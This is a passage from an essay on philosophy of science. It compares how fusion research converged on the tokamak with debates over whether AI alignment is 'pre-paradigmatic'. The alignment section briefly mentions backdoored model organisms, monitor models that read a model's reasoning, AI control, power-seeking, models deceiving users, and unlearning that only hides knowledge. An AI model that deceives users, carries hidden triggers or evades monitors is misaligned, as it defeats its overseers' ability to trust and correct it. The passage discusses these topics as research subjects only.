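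The Bohm losses were an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, because plasma leaked out much faster than the accepted theory, diffusion by collisions, predicted. The gloom of the 1960s somewhat resembled what Kuhn calls a crisis, with some people leaving the field and others calling for a return to basics. But by that they meant simpler experiments, and hardly anyone suggested giving up the underlying equations. T-3 showed that the losses could be small enough to tolerate, and researchers could then treat them as one more puzzle. It did not explain the anomaly, and its own confinement fitted neither Bohm's formula nor the collisional theory.

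### The verdict for each sense

T-3 was a paradigm in the narrow sense of an exemplar. For most of the 1960s it was the exemplar of a single school in Moscow, as one would expect from Kuhn's correction about schools. It became an exemplar for several countries in 1970, when Princeton's machine reproduced its results. The exemplar consisted of a working machine and a way of running it, without a theory of confinement.

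The switch was mostly not the adoption of a paradigm in the wide sense, because the field's equations, goals, journals and graduate courses were all older. Tokamak builders did add a few things, such as the rule about q, and their values shifted from understanding towards performance. Robert Hirsch, at the AEC, pushed them in the same direction by urging physicists to stop playing with idealised systems and work on the real problems. It is unclear how much of the shift was due to T-3 and how much to Hirsch's budget.

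Being an exemplar also does little to explain why the tokamak won. Mirror researchers had one too, in Ioffe's 1961 experiment, which Post called "a classic experiment in plasma physics", and they went on to do good normal science. In 1966 Post and Rosenbluth predicted a new instability that would throw plasma out of the ends of a mirror. Livermore found signs of it in 1975, passed a cooler plasma through the machine, as Post had proposed, and improved confinement tenfold. Tokamak groups at that time had no match between theory and experiment as good as this. In Kuhn's account scientists mostly judge one another's work, and by that standard the mirror groups were doing well. But fusion physicists also answered to people who wanted a power station and could see that the tokamak's results were better.

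## Other explanations: dominant design, lock-in and network models

Theories of how engineers settle on a design may explain the switch to tokamaks better than Kuhn's account of scientists does. Economists and philosophers have also built simple mathematical models of how groups reach agreement, and some of these are relevant to whether the fusion laboratories agreed too soon.

### Technological paradigms and dominant designs

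The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea to engineering. His *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) defines a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving particular technical problems with particular scientific principles and materials. Engineers who share a paradigm progress along a "trajectory" by improving the trade-offs among a few quantities they all care about. Dosi thought that they tend to overlook other possibilities, and that a group that changes trajectory has to start again almost from the beginning. He also thought that technical merit alone seldom decides the choice of trajectory, because nobody can reliably compare undeveloped technologies. Companies and public agencies do much of the choosing.

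The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short guide to the article, presents it as an alternative to two simpler theories. In "demand-pull" theories, new technology comes from buyers' needs, and in "technology-push" theories, it comes from research with little regard to economics. Neither explains the adoption of tokamaks well. The 1973 oil embargo created a demand for energy, but American laboratories had proposed tokamaks four years earlier. T-3 provided the research result, but in 1972 most of the money for large American fusion devices had still gone to other machines. It took both the research and the demand to produce a commitment as large as TFTR.

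Much of the record fits Dosi's account. Other laboratories followed the pattern set by T-3 while they tried to improve temperature, density and confinement time. The AEC, the public agency in charge, chose among the proposals. It would count against Dosi's account if the tokamak groups had kept changing the basic arrangement or had each continued to measure success in their own way, but they did neither.

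However, his claim that changing paths means starting over fits this case poorly. Princeton turned its largest stellarator into a tokamak quickly and cheaply. The two designs were similar, so the switch was much easier than a move from mirrors to tokamaks would have been. American laboratories were also slow to forget the alternatives. Oak Ridge started up a ring of linked mirrors in 1973, when it already had a tokamak.

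The American management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback set out their idea of a dominant design in *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978). In a young industry, firms sell very different products because neither they nor their customers yet know what the product should be. Eventually one design comes to dominate the market, as the Ford Model T did among cars. Most other firms copy it or leave the industry. The survivors then spend less effort on changing the product and more on making it cheaply.

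If the tokamak had become a dominant design in this sense, we would expect less variety, fewer competitors and a shift towards cheaper manufacture. Variety did fall among the large ring-shaped machines. But nobody was manufacturing tokamaks, and almost every important new one in the 1970s changed the design itself, through its heating, shape or field strength. There was also no market, since no type of reactor yet meets the criteria for a working power plant. *Fusion*, an essay on the industry's first fifty years and its new private companies, observes that some of these companies are developing ideas that governments rejected decades ago. The tokamak became the standard experiment, but investors would be unlikely to fund these ideas if the industry already had a dominant design for a power station.

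### Accepting a design and pursuing it

Dosi describes how engineers converge but gives little help in judging whether they were right to. The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). It applies to research programmes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* places among the descendants of Kuhn's paradigm. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of others that they adjust when a prediction fails. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if its members only explain failures after the event.

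By Lakatos's standard, Princeton's stellarator programme was degenerating in 1969. Physicists had several explanations for Model C's losses, but none had led to a successful prediction. The tokamak programme was progressive, though its record was mixed. Compression heated the ions in ATC as Princeton's theorists had predicted, but PLT's confinement time fell short, and Mirnov's rule for confinement came from measurements rather than theory. Mirror researchers had the best record of the three groups. If laboratories had chosen by Lakatos's standard, they should have moved towards mirrors at least as readily as towards tokamaks.

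The test also does little to help a laboratory decide what to build next. Lakatos set no time limit on a degenerating programme, because it can recover, as the stellarator later did. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit rules nothing out.

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, dealt with this in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by separating the decision to accept a theory from the decision to pursue it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, and scientists should accept the one that has solved the most problems so far. To pursue a theory is to work on it, which can be reasonable long before anyone should accept it. Laudan's rule for pursuit, as von Eckardt (1990) states it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition whose problem-solving is improving faster than that of any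 rival.

By Laudan's rule, the tokamak was a good choice even for a physicist who doubted that it would ever make a reactor. Electron temperatures in Soviet tokamaks had risen about fortyfold in the ten years to 1968, while Model C was still losing plasma at about the Bohm rate after years of work. In Tuck's 1969 comparison, the Los Alamos theta pinch was hotter than T-3, but a laboratory could accept this and still prefer the machine that was improving faster. The rule also explains why a physicist in 1980 could sensibly work on stellarators while agreeing that tokamaks had better results, since stellarators had by then improved a great deal in a few years.

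"The tokamak works best so far" is close to a claim about acceptance, and "We should build one" is a claim about pursuit. Both were reasonable for Princeton in 1969. "Everyone should build one" is a different kind of claim, about how a whole community should divide its effort. Laudan's rule allows a laboratory to pursue a tradition that is progressing more slowly but gives it no reason to, so if every laboratory follows the rule, they will all build the same machine.

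### Dividing the laboratories

The philosopher Kitcher (1990) took up this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagines chemists in 1787, when the evidence shifts from favouring one theory by 51 to 49 per cent to favouring its rival by the same margin. If every chemist is rational and well informed, they all change sides at once. Kitcher thought this community would be badly run, because somebody should keep working on the other theory when the evidence is so evenly balanced. He did not think that distinguishing belief from pursuit solved the problem by itself, since a researcher who cares only about having true beliefs has no reason to work on a theory that is probably false. A reason to work on it arises only when other people are already working on the better theory.

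He made the point precise with a model. Suppose N groups divide themselves between two methods, and n of them choose the better one. Let p₁ be the chance that the better method would succeed with unlimited effort, and p₂ the same chance for the other method. Each extra group helps less than the one before, so that n groups have a chance p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) of making the better method work. The constant k measures how quickly effort pays off. If at most one method can work, the chance that the community succeeds is

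p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n))).

This is greatest when one more group would add as much to either side, which gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

Suppose 20 groups work on fusion, k = 0.2, and the tokamak has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a reactor and the stellarator 20 per cent. (These figures are only for illustration.) Then n = (4 + 1.10)/0.4 ≈ 12.7, so about 13 groups should build tokamaks and 7 should build stellarators.

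| Tokamak groups | Stellarator groups | Tokamak succeeds | Stellarator succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| 18 | 2 | 58% | 7% | 65% |
| 13 | 7 | 56% | 15% | 71% |
| 10 | 10 | 52% | 17% | 69% |

Taking seven groups away from tokamaks lowers the chance of success by about 3 percentage points, because the other thirteen can do most of the research. Putting those seven groups on the stellarator raises it by 15 points. With these numbers, it is worth keeping at least one group on the stellarator unless the stellarator's chance of success is below about 1 per cent.

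The model gives the 18-to-2 split if the groups care only about winning a prize, which goes at random to one of the groups using the successful method. Each group's chance therefore falls as more groups choose the same method. With 18 groups on tokamaks, each has a 3.2 per cent chance of the prize, and each of the two stellarator groups has 3.3 per cent, so no group gains by switching. The prize-seekers divide their effort less well than a wise planner would, but better than twenty high-minded groups that all choose the likelier design. Kitcher concluded that ambition can make a scientific community more effective.

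Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for fusion. The first is that only one method can work. But tokamaks and stellarators might both make reactors, and if their chances of success are independent, the 13-to-7 split succeeds 62 per cent of the time, only 3 points better than putting every group on tokamaks. The second is that the first few groups achieve the most. Kitcher also tried a version in which a method makes little progress until enough people are working on it. If it takes all 20 groups to reach a design's full potential, the 13-to-7 split succeeds only 49 per cent of the time, while putting every group on tokamaks gives the full 60 per cent.

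The case for concentrating on one design grew stronger as fusion machines became larger and more expensive. In the 1960s a single laboratory could test a new idea for a few million dollars or less, so building a range of machines was cheap and sensible. By 1974 the estimate for TFTR alone was $200 million. Kitcher argued that in large projects a laboratory director can move a whole team at once and so give a neglected method the critical mass it needs. Garching's group, which was large enough to build one machine after another, did roughly this for stellarators worldwide.

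Nobody planned that arrangement, and there is little sign that the hope of a prize produced it. Crowding did affect what laboratories built. Oak Ridge redesigned Ormak to avoid repeating Princeton's work, and MIT, Gulf General Atomic and Texas chose their own specialities. But these groups chose different kinds of tokamak rather than other designs, so the behaviour Kitcher predicted did little to protect the stellarator.

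### Increasing returns and lock-in

Kitcher's groups hinder one another, but the economist W. Brian Arthur studied the opposite case, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. His best-known statement of the idea is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989). *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) is an early version with the same model.

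In the model, users arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Half of them naturally prefer one and half the other. Each user's payoff also rises with the number of earlier users who made the same choice. In the example below, the users are laboratories, T is the number of tokamaks already built, and S is the number of stellarators. The payoffs are invented.

| | Payoff from a tokamak | Payoff from a stellarator |
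|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that wants hot plasma soon | 10 + 2T | 5 + 2S |
| Laboratory that wants continuous operation | 5 + 2T | 10 + 2S |

At first each laboratory builds what it prefers. Suppose that of the first five to choose, four happen to want hot plasma soon and one wants continuous operation, so there are four tokamaks and one stellarator. The sixth wants continuous operation. A stellarator would give it 10 + 2 = 12, but a tokamak would give it 5 + 8 = 13, so it builds a tokamak despite its preference. Every later laboratory also builds a tokamak and the lead keeps growing, a result Arthur calls lock-in.

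Lock-in happens here as soon as one design is three ahead. The lead changes like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, and it reaches three after nine choices on average. The two designs are equally likely to win, and nobody can predict which will without knowing the order in which the laboratories will choose. A small subsidy can't undo the result. Once tokamaks are ten ahead, even a laboratory that would prefer a stellarator gains 15 more from a tokamak, so a government would have to pay it more than 15 to choose a stellarator.

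The approach that wins can also be the worse one in the long run, even without bad luck. Suppose each laboratory gets a payoff of 10 from building a tokamak, plus 1 for each tokamak already built, and 8 from building a stellarator, plus 2 for each stellarator already built. If each picks the higher payoff, they all build tokamaks. After ten tokamaks, the next laboratory would get 20 from a tokamak and 8 from a stellarator. If the first ten laboratories had built stellarators instead, it would get 28 from a stellarator.

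Arthur's historical examples include the petrol car. Dozens of steam cars were on the market around 1900, and he argues that petrol engines moved ahead between 1896 and 1898 because one or two models were better than the steam cars then on sale. Manufacturers switched to petrol and improved it. He cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. He warns that when returns increase, the success of the winner doesn't prove that it was better to begin with. The same warning applies to the tokamak's record triple product, which is partly a result of the money and people that went into tokamaks after 1970.

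Tokamaks did offer returns of this kind:

- **Shared data.** Each new machine added a point to the graphs that designers used to plan the next one, and everyone learned from Ormak's trouble with gold and tungsten.
- **Computer codes.** Thanks to the tokamak's symmetry, a program that calculates the plasma's equilibrium on one can usually handle another. A stellarator needs a harder, three-dimensional calculation.
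- **Trained staff.** The people who had learned on Princeton's first tokamak could go on to ATC and PLT.
- **Comparable results.** Furth could defend TFTR as a mild extrapolation from PLT, which made it easier to ask for the money. Nobody could say that about a stellarator of the same size.

But these returns were weaker than in the textbook cases. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the subject, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting railways use it. A tokamak in Princeton doesn't have to connect to one in Moscow. Much of what the tokamak groups learned also helped their rivals, because neutral beams and lasers work on stellarators too. Suppose each new tokamak adds 2 to the payoff from tokamaks and 1 to the payoff from stellarators, and each new stellarator does the reverse. Lock-in then needs a lead of six instead of three,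 and takes 36 choices on average instead of nine. In the 1970s the world had too few large fusion laboratories to make that many choices quickly.

Lock-in does not explain why the tokamak won, because that would require the first moves to have been accidents. The Culham measurement gave laboratories a good reason to change their preferences. Under the formula for unequal preferences in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the chance that tokamaks win rises from 50 to 89 per cent if two-thirds of laboratories naturally prefer them instead of half. Chance played a larger part in the tokamak's competition, since Princeton's large stellarator happened to be a poor example of its kind.

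Lock-in is more useful for explaining why the United States went so long without a large stellarator. By about 1975 Princeton's staff, data and budgets were all tied to tokamaks, and improvements in German stellarators did not change that for years. Worldwide, the lock-in was incomplete, because Garching never stopped building large stellarators. A laboratory with its own long-term budget could continue largely regardless of what others were building.

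### When fast news does harm

The users in Arthur's model know what each technology will give them, but the fusion laboratories had to learn this from one another's experiments. The American philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied how the speed of such learning affects the result. The main example in Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) involves four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They give it probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better. The two who think it probably is better try it, and by bad luck both get slightly discouraging results, each of which was 1.5 times as likely if the treatment was worse. When all four share the results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then tries the new treatment, and because work on the old one reveals nothing about it, nobody discovers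 the mistake. Each of the two had a 0.4 chance of a discouraging result, so the chance of both getting one was 16 per cent.

If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have kept going. Zollman ran computer simulations to see whether this was general. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results, and in others the researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed much faster but settled on the worse option more often, because a run of bad luck reached everyone at once and ended the search.

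*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. In the original simulations, the old option worked 50 per cent of the time and the better one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference, the ring found the better option 100 per cent of the time and the fully connected group 99.12 per cent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds instead of 20. Slower communication helped only when the group was small, the researchers collected little data at a time and the options were nearly equal.

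Fusion in 1969 met the first two conditions, since only a handful of laboratories could build large machines and each new machine took years. Whether it met the third depends on whether one compares the two machines or the two designs. T-3 held its energy far longer than Model C, so fast news did no harm in judging which machine was better. But two stellarators can also differ hugely, as Garching later showed, so a single example of each design was a poor guide to whether tokamaks were better than stellarators. Comparing the designs was the kind of hard problem on which fast news could do harm.

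Princeton's decision to stop running its large stellarator looks a little like Zollman's example. Princeton made it before anyone knew why the machine lost plasma, and tokamak experiments were unlikely to reveal the cause. An earlier episode is closer to the example, although it involved one director's enthusiasm rather than a network of rational learners. If Kurchatov had insisted in 1958 on a stellarator instead of T-3, news from abroad would have ended work on the design that later won.

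Researchers at Garching had heard the same news as those at Princeton, but they kept their stellarators. This supports the remedy that Rosenstock and colleagues prefer, which is to have researchers who share everything but are stubborn, or curious enough to keep testing the less promising option, rather than researchers who know less. They also point out that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model, so the network results are better for suggesting what to look for than for showing what happened.

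A related model describes a bandwagon, in which people copy one another's choices without seeing the evidence behind them. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, then says in public which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people all say red, and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to offset the fourth person's draw, and the second speaker's answer is further evidence for red. The fourth therefore says red too, and so does everyone afterwards, whatever they draw, so the whole group can be wrong even though everyone has reasoned correctly.

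A bandwagon of this kind depends on people seeing what others chose but not the evidence they had, as when players in the marble game keep their hands closed. Those conditions were at least partly met in June 1969, when American laboratories had only Artsimovich's lectures to go on. But Culham and then Princeton soon supplied measurements, and every later tokamak publicly tested whether the earlier builders had been right.

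### Which account fits best

The accounts differ most clearly in what they imply would have happened if the Culham team had measured 400 eV instead of 1 keV. If laboratories were simply following one another, they should have kept proposing tokamaks anyway. If small accidents decided the outcome, one measurement should not have mattered much. On Laudan's rule, a much lower temperature would have made the tokamak's recent progress look smaller and removed much of the reason to build one. The order of events favours Laudan, because Princeton cut up its stellarator only after the measurement, although several laboratories had drawn up plans before it.

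Laudan's rule explains why building a tokamak was a sensible decision for a laboratory in 1969, and Dosi's concept of a technological paradigm best describes what the laboratories then had in common. The concept requires only a working solution, some agreed measures of progress and an agency willing to pay, all of which fusion had by the mid-1970s, and not a theory of confinement, which fusion lacked. But it is loose enough to fit many technologies, so its good fit here is only modest evidence for it. Lock-in becomes important after about 1974, when the size of the machines made changing course expensive. It explains the persistence of the American commitment better than the original choice.

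## What people mean when they call AI alignment pre-paradigmatic

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. People who work on it often call it "pre-paradigmatic", borrowing Kuhn's idea of a field that has only competing schools. They usually mean that alignment researchers have less in common than fusion's rival groups, who shared the same basic physics. But the people who use the term differ on what is missing, which may be an agreed definition of the field's problem, an agreed standard of good work, shared methods or an exemplar. A field can lack only one of these, as fusion did before 1968, when its schools had no common exemplar.

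Much of the argument takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post essays and criticise one another's.

### Four complaints

Even the definition of alignment is open to dispute. The ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), say the alignment problem arises when an AI system acts against human values. They add a class of "debatable alignment" between alignment and misalignment, presumably for cases where people's values conflict. A definition based on what developers and users intend would classify some systems differently. For example, a system that helps its user write propaganda does what the user intends, but many people would say it acts against human values.

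One critic of the label replied on LessWrong that the field does agree about its goal, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is good for humanity. That may be true, but agreeing on a distant goal doesn't settle how much of the alignment problem today's systems already have. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic thinks that most current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "pretty well aligned", but he is still very worried about future ones (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Two researchers can therefore agree on the goal and still disagree about whether anyone has yet worked on the hard part.

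This disagreement also makes it hard to set a standard for good work, because an experiment that optimists count as progress may seem irrelevant to pessimists. Optimists think a method's success on today's systems is good evidence that it will work on much more capable ones. Pessimists think it is almost no evidence, because a more capable system might behave quite differently and its builders might not get a second try. A LessWrong commenter guessed that the field would eventually throw away more than 80 per cent of its output.

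In a published dialogue, a member of the team that runs LessWrong described how researchers judge one another in the meantime. Nobody has built an aligned superintelligence, so they rate a colleague by what other respected researchers think, and rate those researchers in the same way. Google's original method for ranking web pages works like this. If a_ij is how highly researcher j rates researcher i, each person's standing s satisfies

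s_i = (1/λ) Σ_j a_ij s_j,

where λ is a constant that makes the equations consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that one school has three members and another has two, and that everyone rates schoolmates at 1 and outsiders at 0.1. Each member of the smaller school then ends up with 28 per cent of the standing of a member of the larger one, although nobody has produced a better result. The other participant in the dialogue opposed publishing any such ranking, since people would learn to game it and it could start bandwagons.

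John Wentworth makes the complaint about methods in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide for newcomers. He thinks that alignment, like optics before Newton in Kuhn's account, has no shared foundations, so researchers must spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions, tools and strategy to everyone else. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* tells readers who wonder what alignment research is like that "there's no such thing", but it adds that most people don't do real alignment research. Leaving out most of the people who work on alignment makes it less surprising that the rest have little in common.

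The complaint that alignment lacks exemplars is closest to Kuhn's narrower sense of a paradigm. One participant in a LessWrong discussion could think of relatively few cases of progress, and doubted that other researchers would agree even on those. The examples were work on why AI systems with many different goals would seek power and on how to make a system indifferent to changes in its goals. Both are mostly theory, and neither gave laboratories something to copy, as T-3 had.

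### Whether the field should want a paradigm

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute, to explain the appeal of a paradigm. A trained reader can place a new paper in that field without knowing who wrote it, because most results belong to a few familiar types. Shimi found that the best clue to how a post on the Alignment Forum fitted into alignment research was its author's name.

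A paradigm might also prevent mistakes. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes hypothetical people who study a gas without the concept of entropy, a measure of disorder. They find a quantity that rises when the gas gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Their data are good, but because they lack the idea that connects these results, they conclude that the quantity must have several unrelated meanings.

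Shimi nevertheless argued against pushing the field into a single paradigm, and saw two ways this could go wrong. Researchers could unite around a basic concept such as agency, hoping that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But a field's first paradigm seldom suits the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and moving from one to the next takes decades at best, which alignment may not have. Alternatively, researchers could fix what kind of AI they want to align and what counts as good behaviour, and work only within those assumptions. They would have a well-defined problem, but nobody would be checking whether it was the right one, and it might not be. Shimi preferred several paradigms to coexist, with some people studying what future AI will look like, others what good behaviour means, and others solutions under stated assumptions.

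Commenters doubted that anyone was pushing for a single paradigm, and Shimi replied that the argument for one had come up only in private conversation. One commenter said Shimi's scheme was itself an attempt to give the field a common structure, and Shimi largely agreed. The history of fusion gives some support to the worry that a single paradigm would narrow the problem. The tokamak groups concentrated on temperature and confinement time, and for years they gave less priority to continuous operation, which a power station would need.

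The LessWrong team member who described the ranking of researchers once wanted alignment to become paradigmatic, but later decided that it should instead become a field that can form a paradigm, recognise when it fails and build another. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* applies a similar idea to individual lines of research, judging each by whether it is likely to lead to better ones. Wentworth told the essay's author that the field was perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. The essay's example is AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The author tentatively recalls that Wentworth considered it tractable but unlikely to lead anywhere new. The test is hard to apply in advance, because nobody in 1969 could have known that the tools tokamak groups went on to develop would help revive the stellarator.

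Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks many people misread Kuhn. On Kwa's reading, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that rival schools already consider important. A paradigm does not emerge from researchers explaining their assumptions to one another until they settle on some average. Kwa therefore disagrees with Wentworth's advice and thinks researchers should find out which problems other schools care about, then solve them in their own way. Kwa names five people whose schools would have to be impressed, including Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike.

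The T-3 case supports Kwa, because a measurement that both sides accepted convinced Gottlieb even though there was no agreed theory of confinement. But Kwa's advice works only when all the schools recognise the same problem and accept the same test. If a laboratory stopped its current models from ever deceiving users, a pessimist could still say that the result didn't apply to the systems that matter.

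Some people would rather drop the word "pre-paradigmatic." The critic who thought the field agreed about its goal also objected that the word often causes misunderstanding, and that Kuhn's theory rests mainly on the case studies in his own book.

### What the leading laboratories share

Whatever the theorists disagree about, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their models in broadly similar ways. They all train models on preferences. People, or another AI model following written principles, compare two answers to the same request. The laboratory then fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that the chance of the judge preferring answer A to answer B is

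P = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95 per cent. The laboratory then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the language model give higher-scoring answers.

The laboratories also check their models in similar ways. Before release, staff and outside testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Another model may monitor what the first one does and read its written reasoning. Researchers also look inside the models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists probes and steering vectors among the most common tools for this. A probe is a weighted sum w·h of the numbers h inside a model. Researchers fit the weights w on labelled examples so that the sum is large when, say, the model is reading harmful text. To push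 the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, they add a multiple of a steering vector v to those numbers, turning h into h + αv.

Researchers often test such tools on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses several, including models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. A model organism serves the same purpose as the pulses of known energy that Weber's critics sent into his gravitational-wave detectors, and it invites the same objection, because a flaw created on purpose may not resemble one that arises by accident.

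A shared test can also falsely reassure researchers. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and researchers can test them by checking whether the model answers fewer questions correctly afterward. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Alignment researchers share many practices, but much of what they share resembles what fusion laboratories had in common before T-3, when they used similar magnets and instruments on rival machines. A researcher can use probes and model organisms while holding almost any view of what makes AI dangerous. Preference training is more than a shared tool, because it is the AI laboratories' main way of producing a well-behaved model. It is a working solution that they keep refining and their customers pay for. That comes close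 to a technological paradigm in Dosi's sense, so "pre-paradigmatic" is a poor description of the work on today's models.

The label "pre-paradigmatic" is more accurate for systems whose work people cannot judge. Preference training depends on a judge who can tell which answer is better, and no laboratory has yet convinced the rival schools that it knows how to align a system far more capable than its judges. The common use of preference training is also weak evidence that laboratories expect it to be enough, because researchers who think powerful AI is coming soon may choose a rough method that is ready now over one with stronger theoretical guarantees that might arrive too late.

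### The return of the neuron

The label is also disputed within mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks, including language models, work internally. Researchers in this subfield cooperate easily across institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a joint list of unsolved problems by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities.

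Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and older research on neural networks. This paradigm includes the ideas that a network represents things and that many neurons can share in one representation. Interpretability researchers also use similar methods, setting neurons to zero much as neuroscientists cool part of a brain to switch it off. They have made similar discoveries as well. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, AI researchers reported an artificial neuron for Donald Trump.

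Sharkey concedes that interpretability may well be pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning instead. A reader objected that nearly every science switches things off to see what changes, so the similarity of methods proves little. Another reader, Adam Shai, suggested that people who use the label mostly mean that the subfield has no *good* paradigm. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* had argued this by September 2024, scoring the candidates out of five. The best candidate, a mathematical account of how the parts of a language model combine, scored at least 4.5 on evidence, generality and usefulness for later work. But it describes a model at too low a level, like a complete account of an animal's chemistry when one wants to know whether the animal has goals.

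Sharkey divides the subfield's history into two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain structure people can understand. They then found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

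The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. Three concepts can share two neurons if their patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

When one concept appears alone, the network computes a value of 1, full strength, for that concept and cos 120° = −½ for each of the other two, which it can discard because they are negative. Errors occur only when concepts appear together, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 if each appears independently 1 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the first neuron takes part in all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret by itself.

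In the second wave, researchers tried to undo this overlap with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations h as a sum of fixed patterns d_i with strengths f_i, chosen to minimise

|h − Σ f_i d_i|² + λ Σ |f_i|.

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. By 2025 Sharkey thought this approach was in crisis. Larger autoencoders split one concept into several, results on practical tasks were mixed, and nobody had a satisfactory definition of the "features" the method was supposed to find.

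Researchers then went back to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model had made sense, but 99 to 100 per cent did when the architecture was improved and the size and training data were kept the same. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Some neurons that appear to mix several ideas represent a single idea that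 has grown, such as one that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap, for example, describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated things but contributes only one. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The reputation of neurons has therefore improved partly because researchers changed what they count.

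*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, also tested how few neurons a model needs. In the pruned parts of the model, keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent of neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) raised the prediction error by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took that 2.9 per cent increase as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it.

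| Model family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises. This is consistent with Cammarata, because a prediction could use 286,000 neurons even if each had one clear function. But a large model may then be hard to follow even if its neurons are clear. inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90 per cent estimate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised a different concern,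 that it matters which texts researchers use to test their explanations, because interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

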